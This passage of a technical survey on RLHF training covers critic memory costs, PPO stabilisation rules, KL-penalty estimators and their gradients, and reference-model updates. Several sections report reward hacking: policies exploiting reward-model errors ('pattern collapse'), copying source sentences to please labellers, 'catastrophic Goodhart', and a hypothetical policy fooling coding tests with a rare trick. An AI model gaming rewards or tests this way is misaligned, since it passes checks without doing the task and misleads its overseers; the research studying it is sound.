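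In a third arrangement, described in InstructGPT's appendix, Ouyang and colleagues used a value network of 6 billion parameters to train policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

| Set-up | Policy | Parameters added by the critic | Increase in trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, shared network | 774 million | About 1,280, if the head is one linear layer | Under 0.001% |
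| Stiennon and colleagues, larger model | 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 100% |
| InstructGPT, smallest policy | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | About 460% |
| InstructGPT, middle policy | 6 billion | 6 billion | 100% |
| InstructGPT, largest policy | 175 billion | 6 billion | 3.4% |

The critic added about 3% to the trained parameters of the best-known model of the period, but it was more than four times the size of the smallest model's policy.

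Ouyang and colleagues avoided larger critics for two reasons. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower validation loss, but their training was less stable, which made them a worse starting point for a value network. Using them would also have greatly increased the compute PPO required. In preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models led to equally strong policies. This suggests that a small critic was good enough, but it does not isolate the effect of the critic's size, because the reward model was smaller too.

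### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter policy

A trained parameter takes up much more memory than a frozen one. In a common arrangement, the trainer stores each weight in 16 bits (2 bytes), its gradient in another 2 bytes and a more precise master copy of the weight in 4 bytes. The Adam optimiser also keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, at 4 bytes each, which brings the total to 16 bytes per parameter. A frozen model needs only its weights, at 2 bytes per parameter.

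Ouyang and colleagues used 16-bit weights, 32-bit master copies and Adam, which fits this arrangement. Stiennon and colleagues kept the weights in 32 bits during reinforcement learning because they found this improved performance. With 32-bit gradients, that also comes to 16 bytes per trained parameter. A frozen model stored in 32 bits would take 4 bytes per parameter.

If all four models have 7 billion parameters, the memory adds up as follows:

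| Model | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 16 | 112 GB |
| Value network | 16 | 112 GB |
| Reward model | 2 | 14 GB |
| Reference model | 2 | 14 GB |
| Total | | 252 GB |

Removing the critic cuts the total by 44%, to 140 GB. Removing both frozen models instead would save only 28 GB, or 11%. These figures exclude activations, the intermediate results that the trainer keeps to compute gradients, which grow with batch size and response length.

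For the largest InstructGPT model, by contrast, removing the value network would save 3% of the memory. By the same calculation, the policy would need 2,800 GB, the reference model 350 GB, the value network 96 GB and the reward model 12 GB, for a total of 3,258 GB.

*Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of running PPO on the open model Llama 7B, using eight GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. PPO with four full models did not fit, so the researchers measured its memory use on a model with 1.3 billion parameters and scaled the result up. They estimated that it would need 111.8 GB per GPU for the models and 220 GB per GPU in total.

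The 111.8 GB is less than half of 252 GB because the researchers used ZeRO-1, which divides the optimiser's data among the GPUs. The master weights and Adam's averages account for 12 of the 16 bytes per trained parameter. Spread over eight GPUs, they take 1.5 bytes on each, so a trained parameter occupies 2 + 2 + 1.5 = 5.5 bytes per GPU. Two trained models then need 77 GB per GPU and two frozen ones need 28 GB, for a total of 105 GB, about 6% below the estimate.

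The estimate for activations, 101.3 GB for a single response per GPU, is harder to explain. It is eight times what the researchers measured for a version of PPO with low-rank adapters, described below, which should need many of the same activations because it still passes gradients through the whole network. Scaling up from a small model may have exaggerated the estimate, or it may include other data, so the total of 220 GB is best treated as approximate.

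Another way to save GPU memory is to keep the frozen models in the computer's main memory. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues with open models. At 6.9 billion parameters, they moved the reference and reward models to main memory and used ZeRO-2, which also divides the gradients among the GPUs. With ZeRO-2 on eight GPUs, a policy and a full-size critic would take about 52 GB per GPU. Keeping the two frozen models there would take another 28 GB, leaving no room for activations on an 80 GB GPU.

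### Low-rank adapters and shared weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the addition is the product of two thin matrices of sizes 4,096 × 128 and 128 × 4,096. Together they have about 1 million weights, 6% of the original matrix's 16.8 million. The rank here is 128, which Santacroce and colleagues used for both the policy and the critic.

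In this set-up the critic still doubles the number of trained parameters, because it has its own adapters of the same size. But each set of adapters is small compared with the full model, so the doubling adds little memory. The four frozen copies of the language model need more memory. At 2 bytes per parameter they take up 56 GB, close to the 53.2 GB that the researchers measured for the models in LoRA-PPO.

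Most of the model copies that PPO keeps in memory are redundant. The policy is the reference model plus an adapter, so switching off the adapter recovers the reference model. The critic starts as a copy of the reward model, so those two can share weights in the same way. Sharing weights within both pairs saved about 20% of the memory and left performance unchanged.

Hydra-PPO goes further by using a single frozen model for all four roles. The researchers first fine-tune one network with two output layers, one for predicting tokens and one for scoring responses. During PPO, they switch on one set of adapters to get the policy and another to get the critic. With both sets off, the network serves as the reference model and the reward model. A variant called Joined Hydra-PPO uses one set of adapters for both the policy and the critic.

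| Method | Full models in memory | Adapter sets | Responses per GPU at once | Memory for models | Total memory | Seconds per response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PPO (estimated) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 111.8 GB | 220 GB | – | – |
| LoRA-PPO | 4 | 2 | 1 | 53.2 GB | 68.0 GB | 18.75 | 50.7% |
| Hydra-PPO | 1 | 2 | 4 | 15.9 GB | 71.1 GB | 6.47 | 55.5% |
| Joined Hydra-PPO | 1 | 1 | 4 | 14.3 GB | 67.9 GB | 5.01 | 46.5% |

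The memory figures are per GPU. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred a method's responses to those of the other methods, averaged over four datasets. Before PPO, the same models had a win rate of about 48.5%.

Hydra-PPO used its spare memory to process four responses at a time, which cut the time per response by 65%. Almost all of that saving came from faster generation and scoring, which took 17.23 of the 18.75 seconds per response in LoRA-PPO. Parameter updates took the other 1.52 seconds. A critic can therefore slow training by occupying memory that could hold a larger batch.

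Merging the two sets of adapters saved only another 1.6 GB and made the results much worse. The researchers called the merged version "highly unstable" and needed several attempts to find settings that worked. It scored lower than Hydra-PPO on the 1.3-billion-parameter model too, at 47.5% against 52.3%. As in the earlier work of Stiennon and colleagues, performance suffered when the policy and the critic shared weights that were still being trained, though Hydra-PPO shows that they can share frozen ones.

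Hydra-PPO's lead over LoRA-PPO is less certain. The two methods started from different models and used different reward models, and LoRA-PPO won on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with 56.6%.

### Rules for rewards, advantages and critics

Trainers also adopted numerical rules that keep the inputs to PPO within a predictable range or stop the critic from disrupting the policy. Many of these rules came from robotics and video games.

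**Reward normalisation** puts a reward model's scores on a consistent scale. Training on comparisons fixes only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would fit the data equally well. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's responses, so the scale stayed consistent each time they retrained it. Stiennon's and Ouyang's teams shifted the scores so that human-written responses averaged 0.

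**Reward clipping** limits the effect of extreme scores. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) tested a version that subtracts the mean reward, divides by the standard deviation, and then clips the result to between −δ and δ. Here δ is a fixed limit, not the one-step score above.

If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, normalising gives −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Clipping at 0.3, one of the limits the researchers tried, changes these to −0.3, −0.3, 0 and 0.3. An outlier can no longer dominate the update, but the two worst responses now have the same reward, and the best is no further from zero than they are. Clipping therefore removes some of the reward variance that the policy needs to learn from.

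**Advantage whitening** applies the same normalisation after GAE. The trainer subtracts the batch's mean advantage and divides by the standard deviation. This keeps the size of the policy update roughly constant when the reward scale or the critic's accuracy changes. It can also amplify noise. If every advantage in a batch is within 0.01 of zero, dividing by the standard deviation makes them as large as those in a batch with real differences in quality.

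**Value-loss clipping** limits how far the critic moves on one batch. With V for the current prediction, V_old for the prediction when the batch was collected and R for the observed return, the usual loss is

max( (V − R)², (clip(V, V_old − ε, V_old + ε) − R)² )

Suppose V_old is 0.5, R is 1 and ε is 0.2. Once training has raised V to 0.75, the unclipped loss is 0.0625 and the clipped loss is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. The critic is trained on the larger of the two, which stays at 0.09 if V rises further, so the sample no longer contributes a gradient. Clipping protects the critic from overfitting one batch, but it also slows the correction of predictions that are far off.

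**Critic initialisation** addresses the poor predictions of a new critic. Starting from the reward model gives the critic a network that has already learned to score responses, but only finished ones. Huang and colleagues printed a reward model's output at every token of one summary. The output was −4.87 after the first token and stayed below zero until near the end, and the final score was 0.65. In all the responses they examined, outputs before the end were almost always negative.

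A critic that starts as an exact copy would make the same predictions. For the second token of that summary, with λ = 1 and no KL penalty, the advantage would be 0.65 − (−4.87) = 5.52. Most other tokens would get large positive advantages too, whether or not they improved the summary. Whitening removes much of this error because it subtracts the part that all tokens share.

**Critic pretraining** addresses the same problem by freezing the policy at first and training only the critic on the policy's responses, so that the critic's predictions are reasonable before they affect the policy. This requires extra rollouts, and the critic's target starts to move again as soon as policy training begins.

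### Secrets of RLHF and PPO-max

Zheng and colleagues tested many of these rules on language models with 7 billion parameters to find out which ones kept PPO stable. They began with a plain version of PPO. Its training losses converged smoothly and its rewards rose, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the responses better. The policy had learned patterns that earned high scores from the reward model without improving the responses. The researchers call this pattern collapse.

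The researchers could detect this problem from three measurements, but not from the reward or the losses. As the policy collapsed, its responses grew longer, its KL divergence from the reference model increased, and its perplexity fell, meaning that the policy became more certain of each token. The researchers recommended monitoring all three during training.

Pattern collapse is different from the problems that critics and baselines were designed to solve. It comes from systematic errors in the reward model, which a less noisy gradient does not correct. The results of the ablations fit this explanation:

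- **Reward scaling**, which divides rewards by the standard deviation of a running sum, did not help. Training followed the same pattern with and without it. Engstrom and colleagues had found that such code-level details mattered for simulated robots.
- **Normalising and clipping** rewards or advantages made training more stable than plain PPO. But even settings that looked stable for a while showed the same steady drift in the measurements, which suggests that the policy would still have collapsed in a longer run.
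- **Constraints on the policy** had mixed results. Every constraint the researchers tried could make training converge, but only a penalty on the KL divergence or on the policy's entropy kept it stable for long. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible tokens.

The researchers concluded that constraints on the policy were the key to making PPO work. They combined the most useful rules in a version called PPO-max, which could train for longer and on more data than plain PPO. They applied it to models of 7 and 13 billion parameters and described the resulting models as comparable to ChatGPT in alignment with human preferences.

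Zheng and colleagues' comparisons between rules are weaker evidence than the table of robot results from Engstrom and colleagues, who trained at least 80 policies for each number in the table. Zheng and colleagues ran most of their tests on a subset of their Chinese data and stopped each run once they had seen enough to compare the methods. Their main conclusion may also depend on the reward model, since more accurate scores leave a policy fewer errors to exploit.

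They found that the reward model's accuracy on comparisons improved little after the first 200 training steps, about a fifth of a pass through the data. But PPO gave unsatisfactory results when it used the 200-step version. The same network supplied both the scores and the critic's starting weights, so the test does not show which of the two caused the problem.

### The N+ implementation details

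Huang and colleagues asked whether an outside group could reproduce the results of Stiennon and colleagues. They listed more than 20 details of the data, models and training code. Several of these are requirements for PPO to calculate the intended quantities, rather than improvements to the algorithm.

Dropout, for example, switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. With dropout on, the same policy gives different probabilities each time it processes a response. If it gives a token a probability of 0.40 when the batch is collected and 0.50 on the next pass, the importance weight is 1.25 before any update, which is already above PPO's usual limit of 1.2. The KL penalty becomes unreliable for the same reason. Huang and colleagues therefore turned dropout off, as Ziegler and colleagues had done.

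Programmers often pad short responses to a common length with the same token that marks the end of a response. Because the training code ignores padding, it then also ignores the end token, and the model may never learn to stop. This affects PPO because the reward model's score is meant to be read at the end token. Huang and colleagues used a separate padding token, and their final models always learned to end their summaries.

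Huang and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with four random seeds and included the failed runs in their results. Quality improved with size, and the two larger models outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. They used a single learning rate for supervised training, reward modelling and PPO, whereas OpenAI's researchers had searched for suitable rates at each stage. On this task, PPO did not need extensive tuning once the details were right, but the short reference summaries, of at most 53 tokens, made the task easy in that respect.

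## 2017 to 2026: the KL penalty, its estimators and its partial removal

In tests by Zheng and colleagues, only a penalty on KL divergence or entropy kept PPO stable for long. The KL penalty is older than PPO training for language models. Natasha Jaques and colleagues used it in 2017 to fine-tune sequence models with rewards based on music theory, and Ziegler and colleagues adopted it for GPT-2 in 2019. By 2025 some developers had dropped it for tasks with verifiable rewards, while others kept it but changed the reference model or how they estimated the divergence.

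### The objective and its optimum

For one prompt x, the trainer maximises

J(π) = E[ R(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the cost of moving away from the reference model. Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, derive the best policy by rearranging this objective. Writing the KL divergence as an average log ratio and taking out a factor of −β gives

J(π) = −β E[ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − R(x, y)/β ]

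The last two terms are minus the logarithm of π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β). These products do not sum to 1 over all responses, so we divide them by their sum, Z, to get a probability distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z

A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Since Z does not depend on the policy, the best policy is π*, the reference model with each response reweighted by exp(reward/β).

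Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of 50% each, and their rewards are 1 and 0. At β = 1, the better response gets a weight of e ≈ 2.72 against 1 for the other, so its probability rises to 73%. At β = 0.1, its weight is e^10, about 22,000, and its probability rises to over 99.99%.

The formula also implies that responses with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference model. If the reference model can solve a problem in five ways that earn the same reward, the penalised optimum keeps all five in their old proportions. Without the penalty, a policy that always gives the same correct solution scores as well as one that uses all five, so the objective does not preserve the variety.

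*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(R/β) as the likelihood and π* as the posterior. On this view the penalty is part of the goal, because without it training seeks the single best response instead of a distribution over good ones. Direct preference optimization later used the same formula to train on human comparisons without a separate reward model.

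### Adjusting β during training

A fixed β does not determine how far the policy ends up from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different seeds sometimes reached quite different KL divergences, which made the results hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let β vary:

e = clip( (KL − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

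β ← β (1 + 0.1 e)

For stories with a positive tone, the target was 10 nats, the unit for KL divergence calculated with natural logarithms. If the measured value is 15, the relative error is 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the measured value is 9, β falls by 1%. Doubling β takes about 35 updates even when the policy is far above the target, so one noisy measurement has little effect.

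Ten nats is a large divergence for a 24-token continuation. At 0.42 nats per token, the policy typically gives each token it samples about 1.5 times the probability that the reference model would. For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues kept β fixed, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

### Fluency and exploitation of the reward

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It encourages varied output, as an entropy bonus does. It keeps the policy's output within the range of text on which the reward model is accurate. In the story tasks it was also part of the task, because labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

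A policy trained without the KL penalty to score well on a sentiment classifier lost fluency. It produced text such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", and two samples for the same story opening were identical. Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus also produced gibberish, because the bonus rewards unpredictable text and most unpredictable strings are not English.

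A programming error showed that text can be fluent and still very bad. The error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty in a way that still kept the policy close to natural language. Labellers were told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy learned to respond to every prompt with fluent, sexually explicit text.

The penalty also failed to stop the summarisation policies from exploiting the labellers' habits. After training on 60,000 human labels, the policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons for Reddit and 84% for news. The researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy. Copying did make the summaries more accurate. Of 30 summaries checked for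 each dataset, 26 for Reddit and 29 for news contained only supported statements, compared with 6 for the untrained model on each. But the researchers wanted a different kind of summary. A KL penalty is a weak defence against copying because copied sentences are ordinary English that a language model can easily predict.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied exploitation by using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and then trained policies against the smaller models. As a policy moved away from the reference model, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the larger model's score rose and then fell. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the larger model's score at a given divergence, so in this set-up it had much the same effect as stopping early. The researchers cautioned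 that this result might depend on their hyperparameters.

### When a small divergence is enough

A small KL divergence protects against a flawed reward only if large errors in the reward are rare enough. Suppose one response in 100 million gets a wildly inflated score, and the policy raises the total probability of such responses from 10⁻⁸ to 1%. The KL divergence is then only about 0.13 nats, because the other 99% of the distribution hardly changes.

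How much the policy gains by moving probability to its highest-scoring responses depends on the tail of the reward distribution. If scores follow a standard normal distribution, the top response in 100 million scores about 5.6, so moving 1% of the probability there raises the average by about 0.06. If the tail is heavy, with a 1/t² chance of a score above t, the top response in 100 million scores 10,000. The same move then raises the average by about 100, and no ordinary β would prevent it.

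If the scoring errors are unrelated to true quality, these responses are no better than average, and the policy gains a huge reward without improving. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) call this "catastrophic Goodhart". They prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies can reach an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference model. The reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, so the paper shows that this failure is possible, but not that existing reward models cause it.

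A verifiable reward of 0 or 1 cannot have a heavy tail, but a policy can still exploit it. For example, a policy may be unable to solve a coding task but able to fool its tests with a trick that it tries once in a million attempts. By the closed form, β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the trick by 22,000, which raises its probability to about 2%. At β = 0.05 the factor is 485 million, and the optimal policy uses the trick 99.8% of the time. If the policy can also solve the task, the trick stays rare, because both approaches earn the same reward and keep their original ratio. The penalty therefore protects best against such exploits on tasks that the reference model can already solve.

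### Three estimates of the KL divergence

The exact KL divergence is a sum over every possible response, so trainers estimate it from samples. In a blog post, Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three formulas. Let r be the probability of the sampled response under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy:

k1 = −log r

k2 = (log r)² / 2

k3 = r − 1 − log r

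The first estimator, k1, comes directly from the definition of the KL divergence, so it is unbiased. But it is negative whenever the reference model gives the sample a higher probability than the policy does, even though the true divergence is never negative. The second, k2, is never negative but is biased. The third, k3, adds r − 1 to k1. The average of r over the policy's samples is Σ_y π_ref(y|x) = 1, so the added term averages zero and k3 remains unbiased. The added term also tends to offset the fluctuations in k1. Because log r is at most r − 1, k3 is never negative.

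Schulman tested the formulas on two normal distributions with standard deviation 1. With means 0.1 apart, the true divergence is 0.005. The standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3. Reducing the standard error to the size of the true value would take 400 samples with k1 but only two with k3. With means 1 apart, k3's advantage over k1 was much smaller. The standard deviation was 2 times the true value for k1 and 1.7 times for k3, and the average of k2 was off by 25%.

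The advantage can disappear altogether. The table shows a policy that chooses between A and B, with a reference model that gives each 50%.

| Estimate | Average, A at 60% | Standard deviation, A at 60% | Average, A at 90% | Standard deviation, A at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.020 | 0.199 | 0.368 | 0.659 |
| k2 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.285 | 0.337 |
| k3 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.368 | 0.674 |

k3 is far less noisy than k1 at 60%, but slightly noisier at 90% because B is then five times as likely under the reference model as under the policy, and r enters k3 directly.

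*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes a version of k1 based on the Rao–Blackwell theorem. Quark, a method that trains on samples ranked by reward, also penalises an exact KL divergence at each token.

### Why a correct value can give a wrong gradient

Schulman's post is about measuring the KL divergence, which people often do just to monitor a training run. GRPO's developers later put k3 into the training loss and differentiated it. Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that this does not give the gradient of the KL divergence, even though k3 equals the divergence on average.

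The policy affects the average in two ways. It determines the value of the estimate for each response, and it determines how often each response appears. The gradient therefore has two parts. For k1 or k3, written k,

∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ ∇k ] + E[ k ∇ log π(y|x) ]

Automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed, so it computes only the first part. If the trainer subtracts βk from the reward instead, REINFORCE computes only the second part.

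For k1, the first part is E[ ∇ log π(y|x) ], which is zero for the same reason that baselines are unbiased. Differentiating k1 therefore adds noise to the update but, on average, no penalty. Putting k1 in the reward leaves out only this zero term, so it gives the whole gradient.

For k3, the first part is −Σ_y π_ref(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x), which is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence with its two distributions swapped. Putting k3 in the reward gives the true gradient minus the gradient of this swapped divergence.

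The next table shows this calculation for the policy that gives A a probability of 90%. A positive value pulls the policy back towards the reference model, and a negative value pushes it further away. The true gradient is 0.198.

| Use of the estimate | Gradient from a sample of A | Gradient from a sample of B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the loss | 0.10 | −0.90 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.06 | 1.45 | 0.198 |
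| k3 in the loss | 0.04 | 3.60 | 0.400 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.06 | 1.45 | 0.198 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.01 | −2.15 | −0.202 |

Although k2 is a biased estimate of the KL divergence, differentiating it gives the right gradient, because its derivative is log(π/π_ref) ∇ log π, the same term that k1 contributes in the reward. With k3 in the reward, the penalty's gradient in this two-response example has the wrong sign whenever the policy has moved away from 50%, although its two component gradients nearly cancel close to 50%.

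The swapped divergence also has a different optimum. With rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 1, the optimal policy chooses the better response 71% of the time instead of 73%. At β = 0.1, it does so 95% of the time instead of over 99.99%, because KL(π_ref ‖ π) becomes very large when the policy almost never produces a response that the reference model often produces. The choice of divergence therefore matters more when the penalty is weak and the policy moves far from the reference model.

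Tang and Munos found the same pattern in language models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems and compared the reward it reached at each level of divergence. Differentiating k3 and using the correct gradient gave similar rewards, probably because the policy stayed close to the reference model. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them, which was large at the start. Using the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while differentiating k3 did little to reduce it.

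### The penalty in the reward and in the loss

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with on-policy data, five responses per prompt and at most 1,024 tokens per response.

Training collapsed with k3 in the reward, as the negative gradient in the table would suggest. Training was often unstable with k1 in the loss, for Qwen at β = 0.1 and β = 1 and for Llama at every value tried except 0.1. The added noise grows with β, so it is odd that Llama was unstable at 0.05 but not at 0.1. Differences between individual runs probably contributed.

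Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss. Of the four set-ups, only k1 in the reward has an unbiased gradient, and it led to better models on both mathematics and college-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The science questions are a partial test of forgetting, since the training data contained only mathematics, but they cover a small part of what a general model can do.

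The two placements also differ in whether they account for a token's effect on later divergence. An early token changes the context of all later ones, so it can affect how far the policy diverges on them. The gradient of the divergence over the whole response therefore multiplies each token's log-probability gradient by the sum of the log ratios from that token to the end. A penalty in the loss normally uses only the token's own log ratio. Tang and Munos found that including the later terms reduced the divergence faster when the smaller model imitated the larger one, and that reducing the variance of this estimate helped further.

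Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, nevertheless recommend the token-level version for long reasoning. The sum becomes very noisy as responses get longer. If each log ratio has a standard deviation of 0.2, as k1 does in the 60% example, and the ratios are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of 6.4 over 1,024 tokens and about 26 over 16,384. The token-level version keeps the standard deviation of each multiplier at 0.2, but ignores the effect on later tokens.

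Zhang and Ba's evidence comes from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to answer questions with a search engine. WARP, a method with a penalty on the whole response, averaged 10.6% over seven datasets, compared with 31.2% for GRPO with a token-level penalty. WARP is a separate method, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap. The result is consistent with that of Shah and colleagues, whose responses were short enough for the less biased estimate to remain usable.

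### Training without the penalty

Many 2025 recipes that use verifiable rewards set β to zero. *A Brief Analysis of KL Approximation Methods k1 k2 k3 in RLHF* mentions DAPO as an example. A program that checks answers does not become less accurate when the policy starts writing unfamiliar text, so there is no longer a concern that the policy will move outside the range where a reward model is reliable. Long reasoning runs are also meant to change the policy a great deal, which a KL penalty would limit. Dropping the reference model saves memory and one forward pass per response.

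A very weak penalty hardly changes the optimum. Tang and Munos used β = 0.001 in one of their comparisons. With rewards of 0 and 1, the optimal policy's odds of a correct answer are then e^1000 times the reference model's, so it almost never gives a wrong answer to a problem the reference model can solve. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, giving only correct answers in their original proportions requires a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats. The penalty still discourages any further divergence.

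Differentiating k1 gives a penalty with no average effect, so it amounts to training with β = 0 plus some noise. In their experiments, this method reached the same training reward as the others only with a larger divergence. Strengthening a penalty that did work reduced the divergence needed. The extra divergence may not matter to a trainer who cares only about the reward, but it means the model has changed more than the task required.

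Results had cast doubt on the penalty before the reasoning models appeared. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization of RLHF*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) trained LLaMA 7B with PPO and low-rank adapters. They used language models to judge its answers against those of an older OpenAI model on 805 instructions, and ran each set-up three times.

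| Penalty | Win rate |
|---|---|
| k1 | 46.7% |
| k1, with negative values set to zero | 47.5% |
| k2 | 47.1% |
| k3 | 49.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 49.8% |
| None | 48.2% |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both models with their average. Removing the penalty did no harm, but the win rates span only about 3 percentage points. With 805 instructions, the sampling error of a single win rate is about 1.8 points, so a different set of instructions could easily change the ranking.

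Sun and colleagues trained only 0.2% of the model's parameters, using adapters, and suspected that this restriction partly substituted for the KL penalty. PPO also tended to make responses less factual, which training with adapters largely avoided. Sun and colleagues did not have the hardware to test full fine-tuning. Zhang and Ba used full fine-tuning with verifiable rewards and found that they needed a small positive β to prevent collapse. The two findings are compatible if a policy needs some limit on how far it moves, whether from a penalty or from adapters.

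The case for a penalty is also stronger when the data is off-policy. Shah and colleagues found that it could stabilise training when the samples came from a policy many updates old, in runs on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B and on general reasoning with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Here the penalty counters the effects of stale data rather than a flawed reward model, so it can still help when the verifier is accurate.

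### Moving the reference model

A trainer can also keep the penalty but update the reference model during training. According to Fawkes and Hartford, the developers of the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models used the policy that generated the current batch as the reference. For each response, they minimised

[ β log( π(y|x) / π_old(y|x) ) − (R(x, y) − R̄) ]²

where π_old is the policy that wrote the response and R̄ is the mean reward for the prompt. If a response scores above the mean, the loss pushes its log-probability up by an amount proportional to the difference, and then stops. The mean reward stands in for β log Z, which the trainer cannot compute exactly. Because π_old is the generating policy, the trainer can store its log-probabilities when it samples the responses and needs no separate reference model.

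When the reference is reset between rounds of training, the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round but not how far it moves in total. Suppose each round reaches its optimum exactly and the resulting policy becomes the next round's reference. After n rounds, the policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(nR(x, y)/β), where π_ref is the first reference model. Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore lead to the same policy as one round at β = 0.1, and in the two-response example the better response goes from 50% to over 99.99%. With resets, the penalty gives little protection against slow exploitation of a flawed reward.

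Zhang and Ba chose a middle course, a reference model whose weights are an exponential moving average of the policy's weights:

θ_ref ← η θ_ref + (1 − η) θ

They recommend η = 0.99 with an update every 10 training steps, so an old set of weights loses half its influence on the average after about 690 steps. The trainer already needs memory for a reference model, so the average takes up no extra memory.

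Their analysis of the training dynamics shows how the moving reference differs from a fixed one. Along one direction in parameter space, let g be the reward gradient, α the learning rate and λ the sensitivity of the policy's output to changes in that direction. Suppose that g and λ stay nearly constant and the average is updated at every step. The policy then settles at a constant distance from its average and keeps moving by

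αg (1 − η) / (1 − η + αβλ)

per step. With a fixed reference, η is 1 and the movement eventually stops. With η = 0.99 and αβλ = 0.01, the policy keeps moving at half the speed it would have without a penalty. The gap between the policy and its average remains stable as long as αβλ is less than 1 + η in every direction, so too large a β can itself make training unstable.

In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the moving average improved GRPO on all six mathematics benchmarks. It raised the average score from 50.3% to 52.8%; the model had scored 43.0% before reinforcement learning. The model also solved more problems at least once in 16 attempts, so the higher single-attempt score did not come from reduced variety. On the search task, the average rose from 31.2% to 34.8%.

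### Correcting the estimate

A trainer can get the correct gradient from k3 by putting it in both the reward and the loss. In the two-response example, the two gradients are −0.202 and 0.400, which add up to the correct 0.198. Zhang and Ba get the same result by multiplying k3 by the policy's probability of the token divided by a frozen copy of that probability. This ratio always equals 1, so the estimate doesn't change, but differentiating the ratio adds the missing part of the gradient.

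The developers of DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model from late 2025, made a similar correction by multiplying k3 by the importance weight between the current policy and the one that generated the data. This weight also corrects for off-policy data, a correction Zhang and Ba prefer to make separately. Correcting for whole responses is harder because the token weights multiply. If the current policy makes every token 1% more likely, the weight of a 1,024-token response is about 27,000. Shah and colleagues note that such weights make the unbiased estimate too noisy for long responses, so trainers usually settle for token-level weights or none.

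Sampling one token at each position also discards information, since both models compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Storing all these probabilities takes too much memory when the vocabulary has over 100,000 entries. Zhang and Ba therefore compute the divergence exactly for the most likely tokens, usually 32, and estimate the rest from one additional sampled token. Adding the two parts gives the right value but a biased gradient, so they subtract a correction term whose value is zero and whose gradient cancels the bias.

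On the search task, this made a larger difference than the moving average had. With the swapped divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), the average score rose from 34.8% to 42.3%. With the usual divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), the unbiased version reached only 36.4%, but a version that deliberately kept the gradient bias scored 42.5%. The bias shifts probability from the most likely tokens to the others, so it works like an entropy bonus. Dropping the sampled token from the swapped version lowered its score only slightly, to 42.2%.

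These scores do not include run-to-run variance, but the gap of about 6 points between the unbiased and biased versions is large. It suggests the policy's main problem on this task was losing variety too early, which an accurate gradient of the usual divergence did not prevent.

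## 2022 to 2024: supervised training on samples ranked by reward

PPO multiplies each token's gradient by an advantage, and most of its extra parts estimate that advantage or limit the damage when the estimate is poor. From 2022, several groups tried leaving the advantage out. Their methods sample responses from the policy, rank them by reward and train on them with the next-token loss used in pretraining. Some label every sample with its rank, while others keep only the best.

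### The diagnosis behind Quark

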